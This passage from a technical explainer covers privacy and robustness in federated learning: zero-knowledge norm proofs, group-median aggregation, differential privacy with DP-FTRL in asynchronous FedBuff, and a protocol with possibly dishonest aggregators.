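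A client can publish a commitment to its update, which hides the update but prevents the client from changing it later, and prove in zero knowledge that the update's length is below a limit. With a suitable type of commitment, the server can add the commitments without opening them and check that the final sum of the updates matches. Each proof covers a single update, so it doesn't require a cohort. Like clipping, however, it doesn't stop a short update that points the wrong way or plants a hidden trigger. The proof also doesn't show that the client did any training, and computing it gives slow devices more work.

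The server can divide clients into random groups, learn only each group's sum and take the median of the group averages. But one malicious member can corrupt its whole group's sum. If 10% of clients are malicious, groups can have at most six members if more than half of them are to be clean on average. With 1% malicious, they can have up to 68. Smaller groups therefore make the median more reliable but give clients less privacy. The server also can't tell which member of a bad group is responsible, so it rejects the honest members' updates too.

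Late updates make this trade-off worse. If the server groups updates by staleness, a very slow client may be alone in its group, in which case the group's sum is that client's own update.

### Differential privacy without control over who takes part

Even a correct sum can reveal something about one client, particularly one with unusual data. Training is differentially private if adding or removing one client's data barely changes the probability of any result. As Nguyen and colleagues write it, for two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one client and any set of results $S$,

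$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta.$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy, which the system achieves by clipping each update and adding random noise. Secure aggregation lets the system add noise once, to the sum. Otherwise, each client has to add enough noise to protect its own update, which makes the noise in the sum ten times as large with 100 clients.

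In synchronous training, random sampling strengthens the guarantee, because an observer doesn't know whether a given client took part. If a round has $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$ for those taking part, and each client has a 1% chance of selection, the effective value is

$$\ln\big(1 + 0.01\,(e^{0.5} - 1)\big) \approx 0.0065.$$

This calculation requires the server to choose clients at random with a known probability. In FedBuff, a client's availability and speed determine which buffers it contributes to. A tablet that is always plugged in might contribute to far more than 1% of them, and an observer may know that. Nguyen and colleagues therefore consider this kind of amplification infeasible in asynchronous training and use DP-FTRL, which doesn't depend on sampling.

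DP-FTRL reduces the noise in the running total of all updates, which determines the current model. It adds noise to blocks of steps arranged in a tree. The total after seven steps, for instance, combines the blocks for steps 1 to 4, steps 5 and 6, and step 7, so it contains three noise terms instead of seven. Any total up to step 1,000 needs at most nine blocks. Each block needs more noise than a single step would, because every update belongs to several blocks, but the noise in the running total still grows much more slowly than if noise were added to each step separately.

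Nguyen and colleagues report that FedBuff with DP-FTRL outperformed synchronous training when the privacy requirement was weak and performed about as well when it was strict. Huba and colleagues left differential privacy in PAPAYA to future work.

A device that participates often still loses more privacy, because each contribution reveals a little more about its data. A strict privacy guarantee also limits what the model can learn from the slow clinic that treats the rare disease, since the result has to be almost the same with or without that clinic.

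### When the aggregators are dishonest

Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks*, replace the single server with several aggregators. Fewer than a third of them may behave arbitrarily, for instance by stopping or by withholding messages, and there is no limit on how long messages take. Suppose there are seven aggregators, up to two of them dishonest, and 700 clients. One round works as follows:

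1. A public formula shuffles the clients into seven separate clusters of 100, each with one aggregator as its coordinator.
2. Each client clips its update and adds a little noise and a mask. It splits the secret behind the mask into seven encrypted shares, one per aggregator, and sends everything to its coordinator.
3. The coordinator waits for enough replies and uses a fixed number of them, giving priority to the clients it has used least often.
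4. The aggregators add up their shares for these clients, and the coordinator uses the totals to unmask the cluster's sum.
5. Each coordinator averages the sums from at least five clusters.

The masks have the form $A s_i$, where $A$ is a public matrix and $s_i$ is client $i$'s short secret. The sum of the masks depends only on the sum of the secrets, so the aggregators can remove the masks from the total without learning any single secret. The clusters must not overlap, because a dishonest aggregator could otherwise subtract one sum from another to isolate a client.

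The method keeps training in rounds, although messages can arrive at any time. Del Pozzo and colleagues chose rounds because earlier work found that asynchronous training can reduce accuracy and treat clients unequally. Prioritizing neglected clients also reduces the noise needed, because in their privacy accounting the variance of the noise is proportional to the greatest number of times any client contributes. Quadrupling that number doubles the standard deviation required.

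The slowest clients may still participate less than the others. The protocol tolerates crashes by fewer than a quarter of clients, and Del Pozzo and colleagues found roughly equal participation only among the fastest $n_c - 2t_c$ clients, where $n_c$ is the number of clients and $t_c$ is the number of crashes tolerated. With 700 clients and the maximum of 174 crashes, this group contains 352 clients, or about half.

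They also assume that clients follow the protocol, so nothing checks for poisoned updates. If some clients were malicious, the rule that favours neglected clients would also give them regular turns.
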